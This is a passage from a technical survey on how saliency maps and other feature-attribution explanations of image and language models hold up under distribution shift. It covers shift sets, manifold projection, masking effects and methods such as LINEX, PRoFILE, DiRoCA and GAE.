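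For images, the researchers tested Integrated Gradients on a network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The scores were 0.992 for noise (a change of about 0.008), 0.812 for redundancy (about 0.23) and 0.987 for changes in the model (about 0.013). These scores are hard to interpret because the attributions aren't normalised, so dividing them all by 100 would bring all three scores close to 1. The researchers leave the image results out of their main table because changes in image attributions aren't directly comparable with those for other data. The maps mostly highlighted edges, and the network's confidence did not fall steadily as the top-ranked pixels were removed, so the researchers conclude that a reliable map may still be a poor description. Their benchmark experiments cover the other four scores but not ERI-D, which concerns distribution shift.

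Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the maximum score, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient. One of their own comparisons casts doubt on whether it is even necessary. A constant explanation had an ERI-T of 1, but a linear model built on its top-ranked features predicted nothing. Gradient × Input had an ERI-T of only 0.21, yet its top-ranked features accounted for 87% of the variance. The redundancy axiom is also hard to apply to heat maps. They note that for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, merging two input features has no defined counterpart in the map.

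ERI-D raises the further question of what an average map means when the photographs are not aligned. Make the same assumptions as in the argument against a single linear surrogate for all photographs: position doesn't affect the network's output, and every wrapped-around shift of a photograph is equally likely. If the saliency method is also equivariant, shifting all the photographs leaves the population the same, so it must leave the average map the same:

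$$\mathbb E[m_f(x)]=\mathbb E[m_f(Tx)]=T\,\mathbb E[m_f(x)].$$

Only a uniform map is unchanged by every shift, so the average map is uniform regardless of which features the network uses. It contains only the average total attribution. For Integrated Gradients, this is the average class score minus the baseline's score, which anyone could calculate without making any maps.

Real photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so real average maps are not quite uniform, but then they partly reflect how people frame their pictures. Take photographs with just two halves, one containing an animal and the other snow, and let each map put all its attribution on the half that the network uses:

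| Population | Position of the animal | Half the network uses | Average map | ERI-D against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left or right equally often | Animal | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | – |
| B | Left or right equally often | Snow | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 1 |
| C | Always left | Animal | $(1,\,0)$ | 0.59 |

ERI-D is perfect between A and B, even though the network has switched from relying on the animal to relying on the snow, a change that a hospital or a park ranger would want to know about. It drops to 0.59 between A and C, where only the framing has changed.

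The comparison makes more sense for aligned images, such as the retina photographs that Engelmann and colleagues averaged. Even with aligned images, the average can change for a good reason, for instance if the second hospital's patients have the disease in a different part of the retina. For ordinary photographs, it would be better to average the share of attribution that falls on each labelled object. The animal's share is 100% in A, 0% in B and 100% in C.

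## Which shifts of an image an explanation should survive

ROPE's shift set lets a few features change, each by a bounded amount. That suits bail records, where one more prior arrest changes a single column. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If five of them may change, the photograph gets at most five off-colour specks, and the worst-case search puts them where the gradient is steepest. A new scanner or a change of season does not alter a picture in this way.

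Real shifts alter many pixels together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls such shifts the norm for deployed models, and its examples include images from different machines and hospitals and lane boundaries in different cities. Even a slightly brighter lamp is far outside ROPE's set. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every one of them rises by 0.1, the total change is about 15,053. An analyst could raise the budget to that figure, but the set would then contain much else besides:

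- With a cap of 1 on each value, about 5,000 pixels could change completely. That is enough to paint over a square of 70 by 70 pixels, which might hide a dog's face.
- With a cap of 0.1, the budget no longer restricts anything, because no permitted shift can exceed it. Every value can move up or down independently, so almost every shift in the set is static.

Either way, the limit on the number of changed features has gone, and that limit was the idea behind the set. One way to keep it is to count the settings of an image transformation as the features. Let $T(x,\theta)$ be the image $x$ after changes $\theta$ to its brightness, contrast, rotation and so on, each scaled so that 1 is a large but plausible change. The shift set is then

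$$\{\,T(x,\theta):\ \|\theta\|_1\le s_0,\ \|\theta\|_\infty\le\delta_{\max}\,\}.$$

"More contrast" means the same thing for every photograph, just as "one more arrest" does for every defendant. Settings such as contrast and rotation angle form a convex set, as ROPE requires, but the resulting images do not. For example, averaging an upright photograph with a copy rotated by 20 degrees gives a double exposure, which no rotation can produce.

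### Candidate shift sets

| Shift set | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every pattern of pixel changes up to a given size | Mostly static, and often excludes small movements |
| Common corruptions | Noise, blur and similar damage at fixed strengths | The next scanner's fault may not be on the list |
| Geometric transformations | Movements, rotations and changes of scale | Lighting and content stay the same |
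| Background swaps | The same object in front of another scene | Needs an accurate outline of the object |
| Changes made by a generative model | Anything the model can draw, such as another season | Limited to what the model has learned, and may alter the object too |

Norm balls are popular because they are simple to search and to prove things about, but distance in pixel space poorly reflects how different two pictures look. If a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, the largest change possible. A norm ball around the original that includes the shifted picture therefore includes every other image.

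Corruptions and geometric transformations avoid this problem because a person chooses them by name. They are also easy to apply, and an analyst knows exactly how each pixel changed. But neither can replace the background, for example to put a wolf on grass. Background swaps can, although a crudely pasted animal has edges that wouldn't appear in a photograph, and the network may react to them.

A generative model can make smoother changes. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and redraws it from that list, so changing the numbers slightly produces a related image. But a model trained only on the first hospital's scans learns how those scans vary, so it is unlikely to produce the second hospital's contrast or a marker in a different corner.

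The set should also include changes that alter the prediction. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, replacing the snow with grass should change its output. An explanation that attributes the output to the snow survives this swap because it implies that change, whereas one that attributes it to the animal's ears fails.

### Transformed, related and complementary images

In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" often covers any data that differ from the training data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity leads people to believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases. They divide such data into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* applies the first three to a classifier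 of bird species:

- Transformed data are the original images after a known alteration. Here they are the same bird photographs with added noise and rotations.
- Related data come from a similar task or setting. Here they are photographs from another collection, North American Birds, which has 555 species.
- Complementary data are what the original collection leaves out. Here they are photographs from 50 categories that contain no animals.

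Whether a dataset counts as related or complementary depends on the model. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, is complementary data for the bird classifier, but the same paper uses it as related data for a model that finds everyday objects. The boundary between the two categories is also blurred, because the bird classifier covers only 200 species and many of the birds in its related dataset belong to none of them.

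The three kinds of shift need different tests of a saliency map. With transformed data, each altered image has an original, so the analyst can test the original's map on the altered image, rotating the map if the image was rotated. Related data, such as photographs of two different birds, have no such correspondence. The analyst then needs new maps, or a claim about parts, such as "the beak matters most", that can be checked in any bird photograph.

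Complementary data are the hardest to justify including. A bird classifier that receives a photograph of a sweet pepper still has to name a bird, and a map can correctly show which patch of the pepper led to the answer. This might help a researcher studying how the network fails, but a warning that the picture does not show a bird would help a user more. For the second hospital, the relevant shifts are the transformed and related ones.

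### The data manifold

Natural images lie on the data manifold, a thin, curved surface in pixel space, so choosing all 150,528 values of a photograph at random would almost always give static. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, vary in only 26 to 43 independent ways. The tangent space at an image on the manifold is the set of directions in which the image can change slightly and still be natural. Every other direction leads at least partly off the manifold.

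Training data tell a network what to output on this surface but very little about what to output elsewhere. The town where every tenant's rent $x_1$ equals their income $x_2$ is a small example, with a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. Here are three models that give identical outputs for every tenant in the town:

| Model | Gradient | Gradient projected onto the tangent space |
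|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ | $(3,\,-2)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |

No amount of data from the town could show which model is right, so the training procedure, including its random starting weights, determines which one is learned. The town's data leave one of two directions unconstrained. If ImageNet's manifold has 43 dimensions, more than 150,000 directions are unconstrained. As a result, saliency maps can mislead people about what matters to a network on natural images, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

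To find out how much of a real map lies along the manifold, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured

$$\frac{\|P\,m_f(x)\|}{\|m_f(x)\|},$$

where $P$ projects the map onto the tangent space. The ratio is 1 for a map entirely within the tangent space. For a random map it is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, with $k$ the dimension of the manifold and $d$ the number of pixel values. With 43 dimensions and 150,528 values, that is 0.017.

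A generative model drew each 32-by-32-pixel handwritten digit from ten numbers, so the manifold of the images was known exactly. A random map would score 0.1. The gradient scored 0.31 on average and Gradient × Input 0.40. The parts of the gradient inside and outside the tangent space are at right angles, so a score of 0.31 means that about 90% of the gradient's squared length is outside it.

The gradient also beat a random map on the other five datasets. For the small colour photographs in a user study, its average score was 0.27, against about 0.22 for a random map. Gradient × Input scored 0.43. Participants judged that it highlighted the object better than the gradient did in 217 of 300 comparisons, and they preferred the gradient in 36. Across all six datasets, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input were closer to the tangent space than the gradient was.

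Higher accuracy does not guarantee better-aligned gradients. During training on the digits, alignment rose quickly and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can make no errors on test data and still have gradients at right angles to the manifold for nearly half of all inputs. They regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. A random direction within the tangent space also produces a map with visible structure, even though the map contains no information about the network.

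The part of a gradient that lies off the manifold is still a correct description of something. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split faint random noise $u$ into a part along the manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. As the noise shrinks to nothing,

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\bigl(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\mathbb E\,\bigl(f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr)^2}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

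The left-hand side is the share of the network's response to noise that comes from the off-manifold part. The right-hand side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For the network trained on digits, this share is about 90%, so the network is sensitive to static. This sensitivity is irrelevant for clean images but could matter a great deal if the second hospital's scanner is noisier.

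### Projecting the map, and what it costs

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose replacing the map $m_f(x)$ with its projection $P\,m_f(x)$. In the rental example, the projection is the same for all three models. In general, two networks with the same outputs everywhere on the manifold have the same projected gradients, because a gradient's component along the manifold depends only on the outputs there.

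The difficulty is finding $P$, since nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural images. Anders and colleagues estimate it in two ways. If the data are dense, they find the image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fit a flat plane through them. If $q_1,\dots,q_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, then

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i q_i^\top.$$

If the neighbours are too far apart for this, they train an autoencoder and calculate how the redrawn image responds to small changes in the list of numbers that encodes it. The $k$ directions of strongest response replace the $q_i$.

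The plane was good enough for small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, Bordt and colleagues needed the autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors of the time. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many values, and they called the task "expensive and challenging" for datasets like ImageNet. Faster hardware reduces the computing time, but they also point out that the autoencoders that produced the most realistic images in 2022 needed lists almost as long as the images. With $k$ close to $d$, the estimated tangent space includes nearly every direction, and the projection removes almost nothing.

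Projection also has a drawback that better hardware would not fix. The first model in the table uses only income, but its projected gradient assigns half the credit to rent. This is accurate for the town, where income and rent always move together, but it would be wrong in a town with rent control, and ROPE was designed to prevent this error. Similarly, a projection estimated from the first hospital's scans discards the network's sensitivity to any change absent from those scans, even if that change is common in the second hospital's scans.

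Projection does not remove the background from a map either. A wolf on grass is as natural a picture as a wolf on snow, so changes to the scenery can lie within the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues therefore define a narrower signal manifold, which keeps only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class, lie on this manifold. When cats and dogs appear equally often in every setting, the signal manifold keeps the animal and excludes the background. But if every wolf stands on snow, the snow also carries information about the class, and even the ideal classifier may use it.

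### Masking is a shift

LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all blank out parts of the image, and so do insertion and deletion tests. Photographs do not normally contain grey superpixels or black squares, so these methods and tests measure how the network behaves under a distribution shift that the masking creates.

It is hard to say why this makes the results unreliable, since the network's output did fall when the patch was covered, and covering the patch was the only change. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this point and argue that the problem is how people interpret the explanation. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. But if a model has never seen a masked input, its output on one depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights,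 and so does the explanation.

Their solution is to train the model on masked inputs. They worked with text classifiers, whose features are words or pieces of words. For every example in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the text. Accuracy on unmasked text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. When they then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the text at random, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

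The training also changed the scores of explanations. One test keeps only the words that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's confidence falls. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each example and kept the best. These selections raised ordinary models' confidence by 1.5 points on average, even with at least half of the text missing. For models trained on masked text, confidence fell by 15.4 points. The researchers conclude that confidence is easier to push towards 0 or 1 when the input is unfamiliar, which makes explanations look better than they are.

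This is good evidence that masking distorts scores, but the remedy requires retraining, so it cannot help someone who has to explain a network already in use. And when 95% of the text is gone, what remains may no longer support the label, in which case the training teaches the model to guess. Hase and colleagues did not test images.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built saliency maps by directly maximising the insertion score, which is higher when adding a map's top-ranked pixels back to a masked image quickly restores the original prediction. The resulting maps were scattered fragments, yet on ImageNet they scored 0.73 for one convolutional network and 0.85 for another, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for the best established methods.

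The researchers then checked whether the network was still recognising the object in the same way. For each original image, they switched off internal feature detectors one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered most, until the prediction had lost more than half its probability. They repeated the insertion test with those detectors off. The optimised maps kept 79% and 82% of their scores, which means the network was reaching its prediction from the masked images largely through other detectors. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off the same number of random detectors barely changed any method's score.

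Established methods, including Grad-CAM, kept between 36% and 46%. These figures are no sign of rerouting, since the original prediction itself could keep almost half its probability. The experiment shows that masking can severely reroute the computation when someone optimises the mask for the score, but not that ordinary masking does so. On a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other, a similar test did not clearly separate the optimised maps from established ones, although other tests did.

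The colour of the mask matters too. In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They masked patches in four ways: with a black value darker than anything in the scans, with an equally extreme white, with the darkest value in the scan itself, and by making the transformer ignore the patch. These are some of the deletion scores on 116 test scans, where a lower score is better:

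| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Patch ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights by which a transformer relates patches, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM beats a random ranking by 0.008 with black masks and by 0.176 when the transformer ignores the masked patches. The gap is probably smaller with black masks because they disrupt the network's predictions so much that their position hardly matters. All the scores with black masks are close to one third, which is what a network that gave every scan the same answer would average across the three classes.

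Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the mask. Their figures support a narrower claim, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in all four columns and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The mask mainly affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one, so a hospital that used black masks could have concluded that none of its saliency maps was useful. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the results might differ for a stronger network.

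### Observed data or possible data

These problems have led some researchers to rule out altered inputs. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, November 2025) proposes a formal definition under which an attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it. The explanation must come from an unmodified dataset. LIME fails because it generates synthetic neighbours of the input, and the usual approximations to SHAP fail because they mix features from different examples. Shapley values meet the requirement if the analyst retrains the classifier on every subset of features, but this is too slow to be practical.

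Their reason is that a model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive is irrelevant to the people who use it. They accept that LIME and SHAP serve a different aim, understanding the model across the whole input space, but think it has few practical applications.

Their own method, DFAX, never runs the classifier on anything new. It gives feature $s$ the score

$$p_s(x_s\mid\text{predicted class})-p_s(x_s\mid\text{all other classes}),$$

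where each term estimates how common the feature's value is among the examples that the classifier put in those classes. In the first town, rent and income would get equal scores whichever of them the classifier used. Li and Ting could fairly answer that the difference affects nobody there. The method also compares values at fixed pixel positions, which is reasonable for the centred digits and clothes in their experiments but not for photographs in which the dog could be anywhere.

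Lakkaraju and colleagues want explanations to hold beyond the observed data because many of the model faults that explanations are meant to reveal appear only when the data change. They cite a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are unlikely to die. This was true in the hospital records because doctors gave such patients more intensive care, but it would be a dangerous rule for deciding whom to send home. They add that analysts often cannot know in advance which shifts will occur, so an explanation should withstand a broad class of them.

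Lakkaraju and colleagues make the stronger argument when a hospital is about to adopt someone else's network. Li and Ting assume that the input to be explained comes from the same distribution as the training data, so their definition does not apply to the second hospital's scans. But their objection to synthetic inputs still applies to a shift set full of static and black squares, since fitting those can make an explanation less faithful on real scans. The set should contain images that the second hospital could produce, including ones that the first hospital never did. A few dozen scans from the second hospital would be enough to get a rough idea of their contrast, their noise and where its technicians put the marker.

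## Fitting worst-case explanations to a fixed network

Once an analyst has chosen a shift set for an image, the most direct way to extend ROPE is to find the saliency map with the smallest worst-case error over that set. The version below is an illustration, not a published method. It measures error by the gradient mismatch, the distance between the map's weights and the network's gradient. For a network $f$, an image $x_0$ and a shift set $\Delta$, the map is

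$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \bigl\|\nabla f(x_0+\delta)-w\bigr\|.$$

The network stays fixed, and only the weights $w$ change.

### The centre of the smallest ball

Each permitted shift produces a gradient, which is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. If no gradient is farther than $R$ from $w$, a ball of radius $R$ around $w$ contains them all. Minimising the largest distance therefore means finding the smallest ball that contains every gradient, and $\hat w$ is its centre. SmoothGrad minimises the average squared distance, so it returns the average of the gradients.

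Suppose a network's score is four times the value of the brighter of two pixels, and the first pixel is brighter in 90% of the neighbourhood. The gradient is $(4,0)$ in that 90% and $(0,4)$ in the other 10%.

| Map | Weights | Error where pixel 1 is brighter | Error where pixel 2 is brighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the gradients | $(3.6,\,0.4)$ | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Worst-case fit | $(2,\,2)$ | 2.83 | 2.83 |

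The worst-case fit is safer, because no permitted shift can raise its error above 2.83, but it describes neither region accurately. In most of the neighbourhood, brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, and slightly brightening the second leaves it unchanged. The map $(2,2)$ predicts a rise of 0.2 in both cases.

The fit also does not depend on how common each region is. It would still be $(2,2)$ if the second pixel were brighter in only one copy in a million, so a single unusual pattern of static in the shift set could change the whole map. This makes it more important to fill the set with realistic images.

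In return, the map comes with a guarantee. If the shift set is convex and includes the original image, adding up the gradients along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0+\delta$ gives

$$\bigl|f(x_0+\delta)-f(x_0)-\hat w^\top\delta\bigr|\le R\,\|\delta\|.$$

The radius $R$ limits how wrong the map can be about the effect of any permitted change. This guarantee holds for the individual image, while ROPE's guarantee about single features is an average over a population. The averaged map has the same guarantee with 5.09 in place of 2.83.

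If the smallest ball containing the gradients has radius $R$, their average also lies in that ball, so no gradient is more than $2R$ from the average. The largest error of the worst-case fit is at least $R$, so the fit can at best halve the largest error of a SmoothGrad map that averages over the same set. In the example it nearly does, but its error in the common region is five times as large as SmoothGrad's.

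The radius $R$ may be more useful than the map, because a large $R$ means that no single set of pixel weights describes the network throughout the shift set, which a reader should know before relying on any map. If the set contained every possible image, $R^2$ would be the distance in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem between the network and the linear functions.

### The cost of the search

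An analyst could start from the plain gradient, find the permitted shift whose gradient is farthest from the current map, move the map a little towards that gradient, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps. This resembles ROPE's adversarial training, which follows the slope of the error with respect to the input. The search for the worst shift is harder here because the error already contains a gradient, so its slope involves second derivatives.

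In a ReLU network, those second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The class score is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, which gives the search no direction to follow. The analyst could instead search a copy of the network with softplus units, which are smooth, and then check the resulting shifts on the original.

Random sampling is simpler, but it can miss small regions. With fifty random shifts, the chance of missing a region is 0.5% if it fills a tenth of the neighbourhood and 95% if it fills a thousandth.

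ROPE also spreads the computation for fitting over a whole population, whereas each saliency map explains one image and needs its own search. With 100 updates of the map and 20 search steps per update, one image would take 2,000 gradient calculations, plus the second derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than 50 gradient calculations per image for SmoothGrad.

All of this assumes access to the network's gradients. If a vendor lets a hospital see only the outputs, the hospital could estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 extra runs per gradient. Several published methods avoid this problem by fitting the explanation to the network's outputs, using fewer variables, or no longer fitting to the worst case.

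### LINEX and agreement between neighbourhoods

LINEX, the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, needs only the network's outputs. It creates several sets of altered copies of the input and treats each set, called an environment, as a player in a game. The explanation's weights are the sum of the players' contributions. Each player in turn adjusts its contribution so that the sum fits its environment as well as possible, with the contribution to each weight capped at $\gamma$.

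The cap $\gamma$ on each player's contribution determines the outcome. Let $\gamma=3$, and suppose the best weight for some feature is 3 in one environment and 1 in the other. The first player raises its contribution to 3, the second answers with $-2$, and the sum is 1. If the best weights are instead 3 and $-1$, the second player would need $-4$ to bring the sum to $-1$, but the cap stops it at $-3$, so the sum is 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two environments, the sum is zero when the best weights have opposite signs and otherwise equals the one closer to zero, provided that the features vary independently and the separate limit on the total size of the weights is loose enough. With an odd number of environments, the result is the median of the best weights.

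A two-feature example used one environment with small changes to the input and another with large ones. The best weights in the two environments were $(-0.033,\,0.098)$ and $(0.084,\,0.102)$. Pooling the data gave $(0.029,\,0.095)$, while LINEX gave $(0,\,0.093)$, dropping the first feature because its effect changed direction between environments.

If an analyst made one environment from each region of the brighter-pixel example, LINEX would return $(0,0)$, since each pixel has no effect in one of the regions. This is a cautious answer to which pixels always matter, but it describes the network less well than $(2,2)$ does, because in each region one of the pixels has an effect of 4.

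In the main experiments, however, Dhurandhar and colleagues made one set of altered copies and drew both environments from it at random, with replacement. The environments therefore differed only by chance and did not represent different shifts. With enough copies, both would have the same best weights. This method protects an explanation against an unlucky sample, to which LIME is vulnerable, but not against a new scanner. To prepare for a new scanner, an analyst would have to build the environments from the relevant shifts.

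For images, they compared LINEX with MeLIME, a version of LIME that uses a generative model to make realistic altered copies. Both methods used the same copies. The datasets were small greyscale pictures of clothes and the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Images | Method | Error at the image itself | Error using a similar image's map | Difference between similar images' maps | Agreement of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
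| Clothes | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.007 | 0.769 |
| Clothes | LINEX | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.002 | 0.780 |
| Photographs | MeLIME | 0.100 | 0.412 | 0.014 | 0.546 |
| Photographs | LINEX | 0.090 | 0.279 | 0.006 | 0.679 |

The errors are in the predicted probability of a class. The most relevant column for distribution shift is the error when a map made for one image is used to predict the output for a similar one. LINEX cuts this error by a third for photographs, but 28 percentage points is still large. For clothes, LINEX does slightly worse than MeLIME. LINEX maps differ less from one another partly because their weights tend to be small. Sign agreement doesn't depend on the size of the weights, and it improves clearly only for photographs.

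MeLIME's almost perfect fit to each picture of clothes, combined with its poor fit to similar pictures, suggests overfitting. Han and colleagues warn that LIME software generally doesn't set aside altered copies to check for this. Conversely, in an experiment by Burger, a local surrogate's advantage over a simple reference predictor was markedly smaller near the explained input than across the whole neighbourhood. Burger recommends reporting both measurements, which would be especially useful for a worst-case fit because such a fit gives up accuracy at the image itself.

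LINEX can also leave out features that are decisive near the border between two classes. Dhurandhar and colleagues show six clothing images where removing MeLIME's top 15% of pixels changed the network's prediction, for example from sneaker to sandal, but removing LINEX's top 15% did not. They report that such cases are rare and that LINEX's top pixels usually affect the prediction more than MeLIME's. But a shift is most likely to change the prediction for images near a border, so a hospital would most want to see the sensitive pixels in those images.

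The method takes little compute. It runs the network exactly as often as LIME does, and with two environments the calculation takes about 2.5 times as long as LIME's.

### Estimating the network's loss

Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, cite ROPE but reject adversarial training. Their method, PRoFILE, adds a second, smaller network that looks at the classifier's hidden layers and estimates its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. To explain a prediction, PRoFILE masks one superpixel at a time and records how much the estimated loss rises:

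$$\text{score}_j=\hat s(x\text{ without superpixel }j)-\hat s(x).$$

In one version, training penalises the estimator only for putting two images' losses in the wrong order. Its scores can then rank superpixels, but the size of a score has no direct meaning.

PRoFILE keeps the network fixed when it generates an explanation, but the researchers trained the classifier and the estimator together and used both losses to adjust the classifier's weights. A hospital that buys a finished network would therefore need a different procedure.

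To test the method under shift, the researchers trained both networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and explained predictions for CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kinds of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. They masked the highest-ranked superpixels and measured the fall in the log-odds of the prediction, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 counts as 2.2. PRoFILE's rankings produced larger falls than the other methods' on every type of damage except glass blur, where the scores were similar. The average estimated loss rose steadily with the severity of the damage, although the estimator was trained without damaged images.

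These results are encouraging, but they don't show that estimating the loss is necessary. The experiments compared PRoFILE with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and CXPlain, which trains a network to predict the effects of masking. They did not include simple occlusion, which takes about as many runs as PRoFILE, requires no extra training, and measures almost the same thing as the test. PRoFILE also provides no bound on its error, so its performance on a new kind of image depends on how well the estimator generalises. A more recent method instead uses the network's uncertainty to choose whole regions of the image.

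### Worst cases for simplified causal models

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) keep the worst-case objective in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on its causes, and an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. An abstraction translates a detailed causal model into a simpler one. The abstraction is accurate if intervening in the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the simpler model.

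Their method, DiRoCA, looks for a linear translation $T$ that stays accurate when the data shift. Let $Z_\iota(T)$ be the mismatch between the two routes for intervention $\iota$ on the original data, and let the rows of $\Theta$ be separate shifts for each of $N$ examples. If only the detailed model's data can shift, the objective is

$$\min_T\ \max_{\|\Theta\|_F\le\varepsilon\sqrt N}\ \mathbb E_\iota\,\bigl\|Z_\iota(T)+T\,\Theta^\top\bigr\|_F^2.$$

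The constraint limits the average squared size of the shifts to $\varepsilon^2$, so a few examples can move a long way if the others hardly move. Examples can also move in different directions, so the set includes changes in the correlations between variables, which ROPE's definition of a shifted population leaves out.

One experiment translated coloured pictures of digits, with 3,072 pixel values each, into 64 variables supplied by an existing network. Felekis and colleagues then tested the translations on noisy and rotated pictures:

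| Method | Error with noise | Relative error, 30° rotation | Relative error, 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach without the worst case | 22,201 | 1,781% | 3,586% |
| Best of the other methods | 471 | 277% | 288% |
| DiRoCA, $\varepsilon$ from theory | 215 | 102% | 106% |
| DiRoCA, best $\varepsilon$ | 48 | 28% | 31% |

The first row provides the comparison missing from the ROPE experiments, and the worst-case objective makes a large difference there. The rotation results are also notable because the shift set was not designed for rotations. But an error of 102% is no better than ignoring the picture and always predicting the average values of the 64 variables. The impressive figures in the last row depend on choosing $\varepsilon$ by its test performance, which is impossible before a shift happens. In another experiment, where the researchers deliberately mismatched some interventions,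 the theoretical $\varepsilon$ gave an error of 459, compared with 306 without the worst-case objective.

DiRoCA does not yet explain image classifiers. Its causal models describe how data arise, not how a trained network computes its output. Felekis and colleagues mention interpreting neural networks as one use of causal abstraction, but they don't test it. Applying DiRoCA this way would require a list of matching interventions in the network and the simple model, and the two would have to be related by a linear map.

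### Adapting a dictionary after the shift

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, from May 2026, takes the opposite approach to ROPE. It waits for data from the new distribution and then adjusts the explanation to them. The explanation in question is a dictionary of directions in a language model's hidden activity. An encoder describes the activity by a small number of active features, and a decoder adds up their directions to reconstruct it:

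$$\hat h=Wz+b,$$

where $z$ holds the strengths of the features and the columns of $W$ are their directions.

A shift can rotate the directions in which most of the activity lies. If the activity used to lie along one line and the shift rotates that line by 30 degrees, projecting the new activity onto the old line loses $\sin^2 30^\circ$, or a quarter, of its squared length. The paper's "faithfulness gap" measures the mismatch between the old and new directions. Some loss would remain even with the best possible alignment. The paper proves that any additional loss lies between two multiples of the squared gap, so closing the gap removes the additional loss.

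The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) corrects the dictionary by first rotating it to line up with the main directions of the new activity. It then refits the decoder to reconstruct the new data, with penalties for moving far from the rotated version. The model and the encoder do not change, so the same input still activates the same features with the same strengths. GAE needs about 2,000 unlabelled samples of hidden activity. The correction took half a second for the language model GPT-2 Small and about 30 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B.

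The researchers tested each step on GPT-2 Small, using prompts designed to provoke false answers. They removed the 32 features ranked highest in the explanation and measured the fall in the model's score for its answer, on a normalised scale. A larger fall means the removed features had more influence on the model's answer.

| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
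| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closes the gap completely but makes the explanation much worse, so the gap is a poor measure of faithfulness despite its name, and the theorems about it don't guarantee a better explanation. The complete method worked well on the smaller models, where it mostly beat retraining the dictionary on the new data, but on Llama-3.1-8B it increased the drop in the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

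If a hospital already has scans from its new machine, adapting an explanation to them makes more sense than preparing for every possible shift. But GAE has been tested only on language models, and it offers no protection before the new data arrive.

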